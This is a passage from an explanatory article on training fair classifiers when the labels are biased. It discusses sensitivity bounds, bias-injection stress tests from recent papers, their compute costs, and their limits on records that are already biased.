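A's true positive rate is 75%, so with 32 hidden positives the strict classifier could disadvantage B by 30 percentage points or favour it by 10. A disadvantage of 10 to 30 points is more plausible, because a classifier trained on the recruiters' labels will tend to reject the kinds of people they overlooked. Fogliato and colleagues similarly think it unlikely that a risk score would identify hidden reoffenders more easily than recorded ones.

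*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) computes such limits automatically under a wider range of assumptions, reproduces those of Fogliato and colleagues, and applies the approach to classifiers trained under several fairness constraints. The calculation takes little compute, but the paper warns that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security. In the student records, for instance, a quarter of the girls who failed have a passing label. An employer with similar records who assumed that recruiters never pass an unqualified applicant would get misleading limits.

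### Stress tests with injected bias

A developer can also deliberately add errors to the training data and see which settings still perform well. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) tests correction methods this way, varying the noise level instead of assuming one.

The errors can also be systematic. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, subtract a penalty from the disadvantaged group's underlying scores, add some noise and then apply the usual pass mark. With grades from 0 to 20 and a pass mark of 10, a bias intensity of 0.2 lowers a grade by about two points. Students in that group who barely passed are then the most likely to get a failing label, while outstanding students are very unlikely to get one.

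They applied this to data on school and university students with similar pass rates for men and women, and kept the original labels for testing. When they scored the classifiers on biased labels instead, accuracy and equalized odds were misleading, while demographic parity was unaffected. On the original labels, they found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but they had chosen data in which the groups were nearly equal, so demographic parity was already close to the right target.

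They did not test in-processing methods. They argue that optimising accuracy and fairness together can lead a model to select the worst members of a minority instead of better ones. There is therefore still little evidence on how reductions, penalties and linear constraints handle borderline errors of this kind.

Stress tests take a lot of computation. A test with five settings, ten levels of bias and five repetitions requires 250 training runs. If exponentiated gradient takes 50 rounds per run, the developer has to fit 12,500 classifiers.

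The more serious problem is that an employer's own records are already biased. If recruiters have flipped 40% of B's positives and the test flips 20% of the rest, the total rises to 52%, so the test measures the effect of going from 40% to 52%, not from zero to 20%. Scoring the results against the records from before the test would also favor the setting that best reproduces the recruiters' original decisions. The employer can use the test to rule out a setting that performs far worse with a little extra bias, but not to find the one that is most accurate on the true labels.
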